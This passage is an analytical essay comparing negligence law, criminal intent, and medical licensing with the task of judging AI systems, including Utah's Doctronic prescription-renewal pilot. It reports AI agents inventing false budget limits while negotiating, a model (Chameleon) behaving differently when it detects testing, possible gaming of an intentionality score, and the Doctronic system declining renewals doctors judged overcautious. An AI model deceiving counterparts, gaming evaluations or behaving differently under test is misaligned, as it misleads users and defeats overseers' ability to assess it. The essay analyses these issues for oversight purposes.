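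Comparing this software with an ordinary careful pharmacist sets a lenient standard where the software is more capable. The software could miss a rare interaction that it was able to detect, and the comparison would excuse the error because a pharmacist would have missed it too. The existing rules for experts suggest a stricter standard. Open Casebook reports that the *Restatement* ignores a professional driver's extra skill in an ordinary collision, but counts special skill where the activity carries distinctive and significant dangers or where the injured person reasonably relied on the skill. Both conditions are met in a pharmacy, so the software should be held to its own higher level of skill.

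An AI system's strange errors raise the opposite problem. Comparing it with a careful system that has the same weakness, by analogy with the rule for physical disability, would excuse exactly the failures that people most want to prevent, since every system of that design misreads the dose. The reasons for making allowances do not apply either, because patients cannot see a tenfold error coming, just as people on the lake could not see that a child was steering. The blind salesman's case is the closer precedent, because he had to make up for a weakness he knew about.

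Tobia's hybrid is also difficult to apply to AI systems because it relies partly on what is usual. The usual conduct of pharmacists took generations to form and no single pharmacist controls it, whereas a few companies determine the usual conduct of AI systems, which changes with every release. A court that used AI systems' usual conduct as a baseline would let defendants help set their own standard. A human baseline, such as the "careful and competent" driver with whom some rules compare an automated car, avoids this problem but brings back the mismatch between human and AI abilities.

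Such a figure may not be needed. UEFAP's *The Law of Negligence*, a text for students, describes the reasonable man as a phantom who personifies the court's own social judgment, and asks why judges do not address the question of negligence directly. For the pharmacy chain, they could use Hand's formula instead of imagining a reasonable machine. Suppose the software handles a million prescriptions a year and makes about twenty tenfold errors, two of which cause serious harm costing $200,000 each. An automatic alarm for abnormal doses would prevent these errors and cost $50,000 a year. The expected loss without the alarm is $400,000 a year, so a chain that leaves it out is negligent.

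P is easier to estimate here than in Menlove's case. The chain can run its software on a million old prescriptions and count the errors, whereas nobody could rebuild Menlove's hayrick a thousand times to see how often it burned. The count is a good estimate of P only if the software treats old prescriptions as it treats new ones. If it behaved differently when it detected a test, as Santos-Grueiro's Chameleon did, the chain would put too low a number into the formula and might reasonably decide against the alarm.

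## Criminal intent: inferring a state of mind from behaviour

Negligence cases rarely depend on what the defendant was thinking, but most serious crimes have a mental element, which lawyers call *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). In December 1948 Joseph Morissette, who collected scrap iron in the winter, went deer hunting on an Air Force practice range in Michigan. He found no deer, so he loaded three tons of rusting bomb casings onto his truck and made $84 selling them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge told the jury that this was no defence, and they convicted him of taking government property. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, because a man who honestly believes something is abandoned does not intend to steal it.

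An onlooker would have seen the same things whether Morissette was a thief or an honest scavenger. The Supreme Court still expected a jury to work out which he was. Unlike most thieves, he had loaded the casings in daylight in front of passers-by and told investigators the whole story when they asked.

Cases like this are the best evidence that courts do consider states of mind. They also seem to provide the kind of example the precedent argument most depends on, in which outsiders infer an agent's inner state from its conduct. How much they support the argument depends on how good those inferences are, and on whether jurors could do as well with an agent that isn't human.

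### Four levels of fault

Under King Alfred's laws, an owner's liability for a death caused by his ox depended on what he knew. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) quotes the rule. If the ox had been goring for two or three days before it killed someone, the owner was not liable if he hadn't known, but the penalty was death if he had known and not shut it in.

Most American states have adopted or borrowed from the 1962 Model Penal Code, which ranks guilty states of mind in four levels. Suppose John leaves planks on a cycle path, and two cyclists hit them and are hurt. The evidence in this table is invented.

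| Level | John's state of mind | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants to cause the injury | He texted a friend that he would teach the cyclists a lesson |
| Knowledge | He is practically certain that it will happen | He only wanted to get rid of the planks, but he dropped them right in front of two fast riders |
| Recklessness | He is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it | A walker warned him about cyclists, and he said he was in a hurry |
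| Negligence | He is unaware of a risk that he should have noticed | He was on the phone when the planks slid off his cart |
| No fault | None of these | A sound strap snapped, and the riders arrived before he could clear the path |

The planks and the injuries are the same in every row. Of the four levels, only negligence does not depend on what John wanted or realised. Even for negligence, the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care, which is more than a civil court would require, and few crimes are based on negligence.

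The distinctions can greatly affect a defendant's sentence. Under Colorado law as Shen and colleagues described it in 2011, a knowing killing carried sixteen to forty-eight years in prison, while a reckless killing carried two to six years, or probation if the judge chose.

### A purely outward test of murder

Because jurors cannot observe what a defendant foresaw, judges have sometimes been tempted to drop the question. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, judged intent in a murder case by what a reasonable man would have foreseen.

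On the evening of 2 March 1960, Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich, in south-east London, with sacks of stolen scaffolding clips in his car. Leslie Meehan, a policeman who knew him, told him to pull over. Smith accelerated. Meehan clung to the zigzagging car for about 130 yards, struck three oncoming cars, and was thrown under a fourth. Smith dumped the clips, came back and asked whether Meehan was dead. A police witness testified that Smith then said he had only wanted to shake Meehan off, but Smith denied saying this.

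Smith told the jury that he had panicked and not realised that Meehan was still holding on. That was hard to believe, because his own passenger described Meehan banging on the windscreen and Smith telling him to let go. But nobody suggested that Smith had meant to kill him. In English law a killing is also murder if the killer intended serious injury, so the case depended on whether Smith had intended that.

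The trial judge told the jurors to convict Smith of murder if, as a reasonable man, he must have expected serious injury. They convicted him, and he was sentenced to death. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced the verdict to manslaughter and the sentence to ten years. In its view, the jury should have decided whether Smith himself had realised the danger during the ten seconds or so that Meehan was on the car.

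The Lords restored the murder conviction. Viscount Kilmuir said that once the jury was sure a sane man had deliberately done something unlawful to someone, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated". All that mattered was what an ordinary, responsible man would have expected to happen. Otherwise, Kilmuir argued, any defendant who said he had not thought about the consequences would escape a murder verdict if the jury believed that this might be true. He quoted Holmes's *The Common Law*, which says that the test of foresight is what a prudent man would have foreseen. He also relied on a 1912 appeal by a man who had strangled his wife. The jury had declared unanimously that the man did not realise the consequences of what he was doing, and convicted him of murder only after the judge asked them to reconsider.

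The outward test relieved jurors of their hardest task, but it also let them convict a man of murder while believing that he had never foreseen any serious injury. Hart complained that a court judging negligence might condemn someone who could not have done better. That complaint is much more serious when the defendant faces death or life imprisonment than when he must pay for two cottages.

### Why England and America retreated

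By January 1961 a member of Parliament had asked for an inquiry because of "public concern" over the case, according to Hansard (1961), the official record of debates. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, later recommended returning to a subjective test, which depends on what the defendant himself intended or foresaw. The Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, accepted this in May 1967 (Hansard, 1967). When the new clause reached the Commons in July, the minister explained that it would reverse *Smith*, and an opposition spokesman agreed in one sentence, according to Hansard.

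The clause became section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*. Under it, a jury does not have to infer that a defendant intended or foresaw a result "by reason only of its being a natural and probable consequence" of what he did. Jurors must decide whether he did intend or foresee it, drawing whatever inferences seem proper from all the evidence.

A defence like Smith's could still fail under section 8. A jury could infer from the swerving, the three collisions and the shout of "let go" that he knew Meehan would be badly hurt. But if they thought he might have been too frightened to realise it, they could no longer convict him of murder on the ground that a calmer man would have realised it.

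The United States Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), for a different reason. David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman, but his lawyer argued that a personality disorder and alcohol had kept him from doing it "purposely or knowingly", as the charge required. The judge told the jury that the law presumes that people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court held unanimously that jurors could have understood this as requiring them to find intent, or as requiring Sandstrom to disprove it. Either reading would violate the Constitution, which requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, including intent when it is an element.

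Jurors in both countries still infer a defendant's state of mind from outward behaviour, but the two reforms ruled out treating the behaviour as a substitute for the state of mind. That restriction would have been strange if courts cared only about conduct. Because courts require the inference, it matters how well jurors make it.

### Sorting guilty minds

Shen and colleagues tested whether ordinary Americans can use the Code's categories. They wrote 150 very short stories, in thirty sets of five, about a man named John who causes some harm. The stories in a set differed only in John's state of mind, indicated by phrases such as "practically certain" or "aware there is a substantial risk". Of the 1,326 people recruited across all the experiments, 201 did a sorting task in which they each read thirty stories, with the definitions in view, and chose the definition that fitted each one.

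Participants picked the intended category for 78 percent of the purposeful stories and 88 percent of the blameless ones, but for only 50 percent of the knowing, 40 percent of the reckless and 48 percent of the negligent ones. Guessing would have scored 20 percent. Nine criminal law professors who sorted the same stories were right 84 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, people recommended punishments without seeing the definitions. The punishments they recommended for knowing and reckless harm differed reliably in only six of the thirty sets of stories, and in one of those six they punished the reckless harm more heavily.

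Shen and colleagues point out that stating John's mental state in the scenario made the task easier than a juror's, since no witness testifies that the defendant was "consciously aware of a substantial risk". In *Decoding Guilty Minds*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced these labels with evidence. They also asked whether John knew a fact, the issue in many real trials, rather than whether he foresaw a harm. In one of their nine scenarios, border guards find cocaine in John's car after he visits an uncle who spends time with drug dealers. In the knowing version, John opens the duffel bag, sees the cocaine and nods. In the reckless version, his sister doubts that the bag holds a birthday present, the uncle winks and says it is coffee, and John takes $100 to carry it unopened. In the negligent version, he accepts a gift-wrapped box without looking inside. In the blameless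 version, the uncle hides the drugs in the car while John is asleep.

Averaged over the nine scenarios, the choices were as follows.

| Evidence designed to suggest | Chose knowing | Chose reckless | Chose negligent | Chose blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 81% | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| Recklessness | 28% | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| Negligence | 8% | 28% | 53% | 11% |
| No fault | 3% | 4% | 20% | 74% |

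People did well when the evidence was clear. In the story where the uncle winks, their answers split three ways, and Ginther and colleagues accept that all three were plausible. About a quarter of people found John at fault in the blameless stories, such as the one in which his uncle hides the drugs while John sleeps, and those answers are harder to defend.

More worryingly, requiring knowledge made almost no difference when people had to give a verdict. This time the researchers told them that the reckless John thought there was "a good chance" that the bag contained drugs. 82 percent convicted him under a statute that did not mention any state of mind, and 81 percent convicted him under one that required that he *knowingly* carried drugs, even though the word was in bold with a definition underneath. In a final experiment, people who knew that a conviction required knowledge were also more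 likely to say that John had it, 33 percent against 18 percent. Ginther and colleagues suspect that most did this unconsciously, having already decided that he deserved to be convicted, but they could not rule out that some knew they were ignoring the statute.

Real jurors hear lawyers argue and then deliberate together, which might correct some of this. A deeper limitation is that John is fictional, so there is no fact about what he knew. The experiments therefore measure how often people agree with the researchers' reading of the evidence, which doesn't show how often they would judge a real person's state of mind correctly.

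### Spotting a lie

Research on lying can measure how accurately people detect lies, because the experimenter knows who lied. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies with 24,483 participants. The participants watched, heard or read statements and judged whether each was true or a lie, without training or instruments such as the polygraph. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They correctly judged 61 percent of the true statements but only 47 percent of the lies.

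Suppose a juror with these abilities hears 1,000 statements, half of them lies. The juror will reject 235 of the lies and 195 of the true statements, so a rejected statement has only about a 55 percent chance of being a lie.

Witness testimony can make a verdict on intent more reliable than one based on reading the defendant's face, which would be little better than a guess. At Smith's trial, several drivers and his own passenger contradicted his story that he hadn't noticed Meehan, so the jury could reject it without studying his expression. To decide what he foresaw in those ten seconds, however, the jury had little beyond his own word and their sense of what anyone in his position would have realised.

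### Intent as a tool for allocating responsibility

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think that this picture of jurors searching for a hidden fact is misleading. They argue that legal intent is a tool courts use to decide who is responsible, and has never simply been a report on anyone's inner state. In contract law, it determines which promises are binding, so Zehmer had to sell his farm whatever he privately meant. In criminal law, courts use it to grade blame. They even convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge to them.

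If that is right, courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional when doing so would serve a particular legal purpose, without deciding whether the system really has intentions. They can then hold the people behind the system responsible. Gervais and Nay do not propose to punish AI systems or make them legal persons.

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents show the kinds of behaviour from which courts infer intent in people. In fifty trials, they told an agent to build a small web server that checks its users' identity, and sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and hardly ever simply repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of sabotage struck at once, because it abandoned the broken tools and started again with a different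 approach. Gervais and Nay compare this to a defendant who keeps adapting to obstacles, which criminal courts treat as a sign of purpose.

In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. One had to keep costs down and obtain the source code, while the other had to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. They reached agreement every time. During the negotiations they invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay point out that a company is generally bound by misrepresentations that a human agent makes within the scope of the job, and they see no reason to exempt it when the negotiator is software.

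These results are good evidence that agents pursue their assigned tasks with some ingenuity, but weaker evidence of intent. A chess program also adapts to every obstacle and never drifts from trying to win. The server experiment gave the agent no reason to prefer another goal, so any system that reliably follows instructions would have scored zero for drift. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. Gervais and Nay offer this as a further sign of autonomy, but it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

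The history of *Smith* is awkward for Gervais and Nay's theory. Kilmuir's test worked well as a tool for allocating responsibility, because it was easy to apply, treated everyone alike and left no doubt about who answered for Meehan's death. Parliament abolished it because it could make a man a murderer for something he had never foreseen. Deciding which states of mind deserve punishment is a choice about values, so Gervais and Nay could reply that Parliament merely exchanged one tool for a better one. But since section 8, what the defendant foresaw has been a matter of fact that a court can get wrong, just as the police can be wrong about whether a car broke the speed limit, even though the limit itself is a choice.

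Gervais and Nay call criminal law the harder case, because intent there is a basis for moral blame as well as a way of distributing losses. Their theory fits contracts much better. Alignment is closer to the criminal case in this respect, because whether a system will follow its norms when nobody is checking is a fact about the system. A regulator might have good reasons to *treat* a system as aligned for some legal purpose, but doing so would not make it any safer to give the system unsupervised access to a bank account.

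### Reading others by analogy with ourselves

Jurors have a great advantage in judging Smith because they can imagine driving with a man clinging to the door and ask themselves what they would have expected to happen to him. The old presumption that people intend the natural consequences of their acts is a rough generalisation from experiences of this kind. It is usually true because nearly all adults know what happens to someone who falls in front of a moving car.

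The analogy is imperfect even between people. Shen and colleagues describe a study by Justin Levinson in which students in Beijing and at two American universities read about the same ambiguous crimes, and the Chinese students attributed guiltier states of mind on average. The analogy also fails for people in unusual conditions, such as Erma Veith, who thought God was steering her car. But when jurors cannot imagine a defendant's state of mind, they can hear from doctors who have studied many similar people.

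The analogy with our own minds is much weaker for an AI system. If a human negotiator invents a budget limit, we assume that he knows the real figure and wants the other side to believe a false one, because that is what we would be doing in his place. A language model has learned from vast numbers of human texts, in which people who haggle often claim to have a limit. When it invents one, it may be deceiving its counterpart, or it may be producing the sort of sentence that usually comes next in a negotiation, and its words could be the same either way. Gervais and Nay observe that fluent conversation triggers the same habits of interpretation that people use on one another, and they regard this as a reasonable response to complex behaviour. But the reason to trust those habits in court is their very long record with human beings, which they lack with chatbots.

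Investigators have some compensating advantages when they judge an AI agent. Engineers can return it to the same situation a thousand times with small changes, which was impossible with Smith, and many agents write out reasoning that can serve as evidence. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes replacing intuition with a score. Evaluators would rate a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then average the five ratings. A high average would call for closer human supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari say they have not yet validated the test and that systems might game it. Even a perfect version would measure how single-mindedly a system pursues its goals, so a thoroughly aligned agent and a thoroughly misaligned one could both score 4.

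For now, proposals to apply criminal law to AI mostly depend on what a person knew or intended. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) sets out three possibilities that the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy described. A person might use a program to commit a crime, much as a dog's owner might order it to attack. A programmer might know that a crime was a natural and probable consequence of the program's use. Or a court might hold the system itself liable, which is easiest for offences such as speeding that require no guilty mind. Gervais and Nay favour prosecuting people for recklessness if they release a system into a dangerous setting while aware of a serious and unjustifiable risk.

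Suppose a firm's engineers saw their negotiating agent invent budget limits in testing, discussed by email whether it might defraud customers, and released it anyway. A jury could infer what the engineers knew from this evidence, as it would in any other case. If they had instead cancelled the tests to avoid finding out, they would resemble John with his unopened bag. Many American courts accept such *wilful blindness* in place of knowledge if the defendant was aware of the risk and took deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth.

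## Professional licensing: doctors, and proposals to license medical AI

A medical board that licenses a thirty-year-old doctor is predicting what she will do for the next thirty-five years, mostly in private, with patients who often can't tell good treatment from bad. A criminal court, by contrast, judges what a defendant meant to do on one past occasion. A medical licence is therefore a verdict on a disposition, and a closer precedent for an alignment verdict than anything in negligence law. It also tests the fourth premise of the precedent argument, that some verdicts on dispositions remain accurate for conduct nobody had yet seen.

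American states took up medical licensing in the late nineteenth century, when doctors' training varied widely and many of the remedies on sale were dubious. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, recounts in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) how the Flexner Report of 1910 exposed the uneven quality of medical schools and led to standard training. He thinks medical AI is now in a similar state and needs a similar solution.

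### How a doctor earns and keeps a licence

Licensing requirements differ between countries and between American states. In the United States, applicants usually start with four years at an accredited medical school and the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Graduates then become residents, who treat patients under senior doctors and get more freedom as those doctors come to trust them. States require one to three years of residency for a full licence, though residency in most specialties lasts three to seven. The state medical board also checks the applicant's identity, criminal record and references.

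A full medical licence usually covers every specialty, so a dermatologist could legally perform heart surgery. Hospitals prevent this by granting each doctor *privileges* for particular procedures, reviewing the results, and suspending the privileges if the doctor's work looks unsafe. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have a narrower *scope of practice*, and many need an agreement with a supervising doctor.

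A doctor renews her licence every one to three years by paying a fee, declaring any convictions, and showing that she has attended enough courses. Otherwise the board hears about her mainly when someone complains. It can then fine her, order retraining, or suspend or revoke her licence. It reports serious disciplinary action to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals consult, so that a doctor who loses her licence in one state can't quietly start again in another.

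| Stage | What somebody observes | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | Answers to several days of questions | That the candidate will use her knowledge when she is tired or busy |
| Residency | Years of work with patients | That supervisors report weaknesses frankly, and that she won't change when they leave |
| Scope and privileges | Her training, and the results of her procedures | That she stays within her competence in her own office |
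| Renewal | Forms and course certificates | That her declarations are true and the courses taught her something |
| Complaints and discipline | Cases that somebody noticed and reported | That harmed patients know what harmed them |

Residency gives the best view of a doctor's disposition. Her supervisors see how she treats a rude patient at four in the morning, and pretending for three years is much harder than pretending for a day. Hardly anyone watches her once she practices on her own.

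### How well the early signals predict

Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's national clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. In this examination, candidates met actors trained to play patients, and examiners marked how well the candidates communicated. By 2005 the regulators had received 1,116 complaints about these doctors and retained 696 of them after investigation. About 17 percent of the doctors had at least one retained complaint.

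A communication score two standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from the 84th percentile to the 16th, was associated with 38 percent more retained complaints, or about four a year per hundred doctors instead of three. The score helped predict complaints even after accounting for written exam results. That is a respectable result for a test lasting a few hours, but neither Canada nor the United States still runs a national examination of this kind. Both dropped theirs in 2021, after the pandemic made it hard to bring candidates and actors together.

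Maxine Papadakis and colleagues (2005) searched for unprofessional behaviour in the student files of 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state boards had later disciplined, and of 469 matched graduates whom no board had disciplined. They found it in 39 percent of the disciplined doctors' files and 19 percent of the others. After adjustment for other differences, students with such a record had three times the odds of later discipline. Severe irresponsibility was the strongest predictor, with odds more than eight times as high, although so few students showed it that the true figure could be anywhere from about two to forty. Poor grades and low entrance scores were much weaker predictors.

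Graduates with a bad student record have three times the odds of later discipline, but that link is too weak to justify refusing them a licence. If boards eventually discipline 2 percent of 10,000 graduates, Papadakis's percentages imply that 78 of those 200 have a bad student record, as do 1,862 of the 9,800 who are never disciplined. A board that refused a licence to everyone with such a record would reject about 24 doctors who would never be disciplined for each one who would, and it would still license 122 of the 200.

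American lawyers face more direct questions about their character. Before admitting them, bar authorities ask about convictions, debts, dishonesty at university and other matters. Leslie Levin, Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman (2015) compared the application files of 1,343 lawyers who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992 with their later disciplinary records. Some answers were associated with a higher risk of discipline, but even in combination they predicted it poorly. Only about 2.5 percent of the lawyers admitted in those years were ever disciplined, so an applicant with twice that risk would still have a 95 percent chance of never being disciplined.

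These findings support only a modest version of the fourth premise. What examiners and teachers observe does help predict later conduct across groups, but it is a poor guide to how any one person will behave. Licensing boards can accept this because most medical school graduates become acceptable doctors anyway, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI systems.

### Harold Shipman

All three studies count a professional as sound if no regulator found fault. By that measure, Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, would have counted as sound for two decades. A public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith found that he had killed 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, and estimated the total at about 250. Most were elderly women, and he usually killed them by injecting diamorphine, or medical heroin.

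The authorities did have one warning, his 1976 conviction for forging prescriptions to supply his own addiction to pethidine, another opioid. The General Medical Council, which registers British doctors, sent him a warning letter and let him keep working. The decision had some justification, because many doctors recover from addiction and practise safely.

After that, the licensing system had little chance of catching Shipman. He was a competent doctor, his patients liked him, and he signed their death certificates himself. A cremation required a second doctor's signature, but the second doctor relied largely on Shipman's account. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, who worked at a nearby practice that countersigned his cremation forms, told the coroner that too many of his patients were dying. The police investigated without checking whether he had a criminal record, then closed the case, and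 he killed three more people. The last was Kathleen Grundy, whose will he had forged to leave himself her estate. Her daughter, a solicitor, saw that the will was fake. The Council struck him off in February 2000, after a jury convicted him of fifteen murders.

The inquiry led to several reforms. Since 2012, British doctors have had to *revalidate* every five years on the basis of annual appraisals and feedback from colleagues and patients. Shipman would probably have passed, because doctors assemble much of this evidence themselves and the patient feedback comes only from those still alive. The newer system of medical examiners would have been a greater obstacle. Since September 2024, an independent doctor has had to review every death in England and Wales that a coroner does not investigate, and give the family a chance to raise concerns.

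Counting deaths might have exposed Shipman earliest. David Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2003) applied a statistical alarm, of the kind factories use to detect faulty production lines, to his death certificates and found that it could have gone off in the mid-1980s. Such an alarm also goes off for innocent doctors with many nursing-home patients, so someone has to investigate each case. But a death count, unlike an appraisal, doesn't depend on the impression the doctor makes.

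### Two proposals for licensing AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device, which works well for a program with one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. But a language model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and answer patients' questions. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) therefore propose that regulators license such systems much as they license human clinicians.

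Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how medical AI could be licensed in much the same way as doctors. A system would first have to pass tests of each skill it claimed, then complete a "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited health centre. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Every year the developer would rerun updated tests and report clinical results. A digital licensing board would hear complaints, publish a list of disciplined models, and have the power to put a system on probation, demand a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence. For riskier work, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for mistakes, while developers would become liable as their systems gained independence.

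*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) addresses systems that make care decisions without a clinician checking each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Alon Bergman described how licensing might work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the USMLE, and on any relevant specialist examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a one- or two-year licence for that setting and a defined scope. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician. Bergman wants Congress to create a federal office to run the scheme, paid for by developers' fees.

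The median is a higher standard than human candidates must meet, since nearly half of those who pass score below it, but it may not be very informative. Bressman wrote in April that passing a board-style examination "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models that excel at test questions may still make things up, flatter the user or give erratic answers in real clinics. The examiners would also have to release a median that they no longer publish, because the USMLE has reported its first step only as pass or fail since 2022.

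### Utah lets a chatbot renew prescriptions

Utah acted without waiting for Congress. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend specific rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. In January 2026, the office let Doctronic, a company that markets its chatbot as an AI doctor, start renewing prescriptions. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

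Someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets, for example, can open Doctronic's website, prove her identity and photograph the bottle. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies and any change in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply; otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

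Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits Doctronic's system to 192 listed drugs. The system may not handle controlled substances, start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan. The supervised period has three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
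| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Bressman as saying that Utah was "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever the state chose to call it. The arrangement is much weaker than a licence in one respect. A doctor whose licence is under threat can demand a hearing, but either side can end Utah's twelve-month agreement at any time for any reason. Under its terms, the agreement is also not an endorsement, and injured patients can still sue.

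Doctronic got into the programme partly because of its own research. In 500 urgent-care consultations, its system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2 percent. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing new complaints is also a different task from renewing old prescriptions, so most of the evidence for judging the system had to come from the pilot.

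### The medical board asks the state to stop

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

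The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal, and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan. It called the board's role advisory and suggested in a footnote that the members had sidestepped the law on open meetings by writing their letter outside an open meeting. The reply answers the board's worry about phase one, but not about phase three, when most renewals would go out without a doctor seeing them.

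Others took the board's side. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the call for suspension in May, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the board, the State of Utah asks for help assessing about forty new proposals and lists physician-style licensing, with a state-monitored "digital residency", as one possible long-term model.

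### What the first months showed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and no solid evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes fuller figures released in May. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. When the system declined to renew and passed a case on, doctors thought that decision was right 69 percent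 of the time and too cautious the rest.

The 97 percent agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because a second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. No one rechecked the other 91 percent, some of which a tired reviewer might have approved by mistake. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. According to its slides, which make a fairer comparison, the doctors agree with the system about as often as with one another.

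Rare disasters are also hard to detect in a few hundred cases. Suppose the system approves a dangerous renewal for one patient in 5,000. The chance of seeing at least one such error is about 5 percent in the first 250 patients and about 22 percent in all 1,250 patients in the first two phases. The pilot would most likely reach phase three without one, and the system would then make about twenty such errors in every 100,000 patients.

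Once doctors stop checking every case, the state will depend more on reports of harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome it learns of, and patients can complain to the state directly. But a patient who collapses at home from a drug interaction may never connect it with a website she used two months earlier. Shipman's case suggests a better safeguard, which is to compare the renewals with hospital and death records that the company does not control.

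Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Doctronic had dropped one drug from the list and hoped to add others later. Fierce Healthcare reported that in phase two the company would check a 10 percent sample, far less than the full review in the agreement. By October the state had moved on to riskier tasks with other companies. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health's system could write first prescriptions for acne under a doctor's oversight, for a price starting at $4.99 a month. Four days later, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that there were four pilots. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello had warned of this kind of scope creep.

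### What an examination leaves out

The USMLE needs only a few days of questions because the people who take it have a great deal in common. Its examiners don't check that a candidate can read a decimal point. If she knows the right dose of a heart drug, they can assume that she would also notice if her patient was drunk or was the wrong person. She learned to do those things long before medical school, and people who have the abilities that the examination tests rarely lack these more basic ones.

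A language model that can identify medical conditions may still fail to help the people who consult it. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Given the descriptions directly, three language models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. Users left out important details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

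Those models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better with real people, but an examination score would not show whether they do. The supervised period is therefore the more valuable part of both licensing proposals, and Utah deserves credit for monitoring its system with real patients from the start.

AI systems are easier to examine than doctors in some ways. Doctronic, for example, has committed to logging every step of its system's decisions. Reviewers can also apply what they learn about one copy to every identical copy, whereas a board has to assess each doctor separately. But identical copies share the same flaws, so a flaw in a licensed model would endanger everyone who used it, while a careless doctor endangers perhaps two thousand patients.

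### When the practitioner changes

A doctor who takes a course still has the same habits and record afterwards. An update to an AI model, however, can change its behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, so it is unclear how much of the model's earlier record still counts.

Doctronic's pilot already raises the problem. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since reviewers had found it too cautious. That is a sensible response to the data, but the 91 percent agreement rate describes only renewals that the cautious version approved. The additional renewals would come from cases that version had thought doubtful, and doctors agreed with its caution in more than two thirds of those. If the tuned version started phase two with the old version's record, its patients would be relying on a review of a different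 system. Starting again at patient one after every adjustment would be safer, but it would also discourage the company from fixing small faults.

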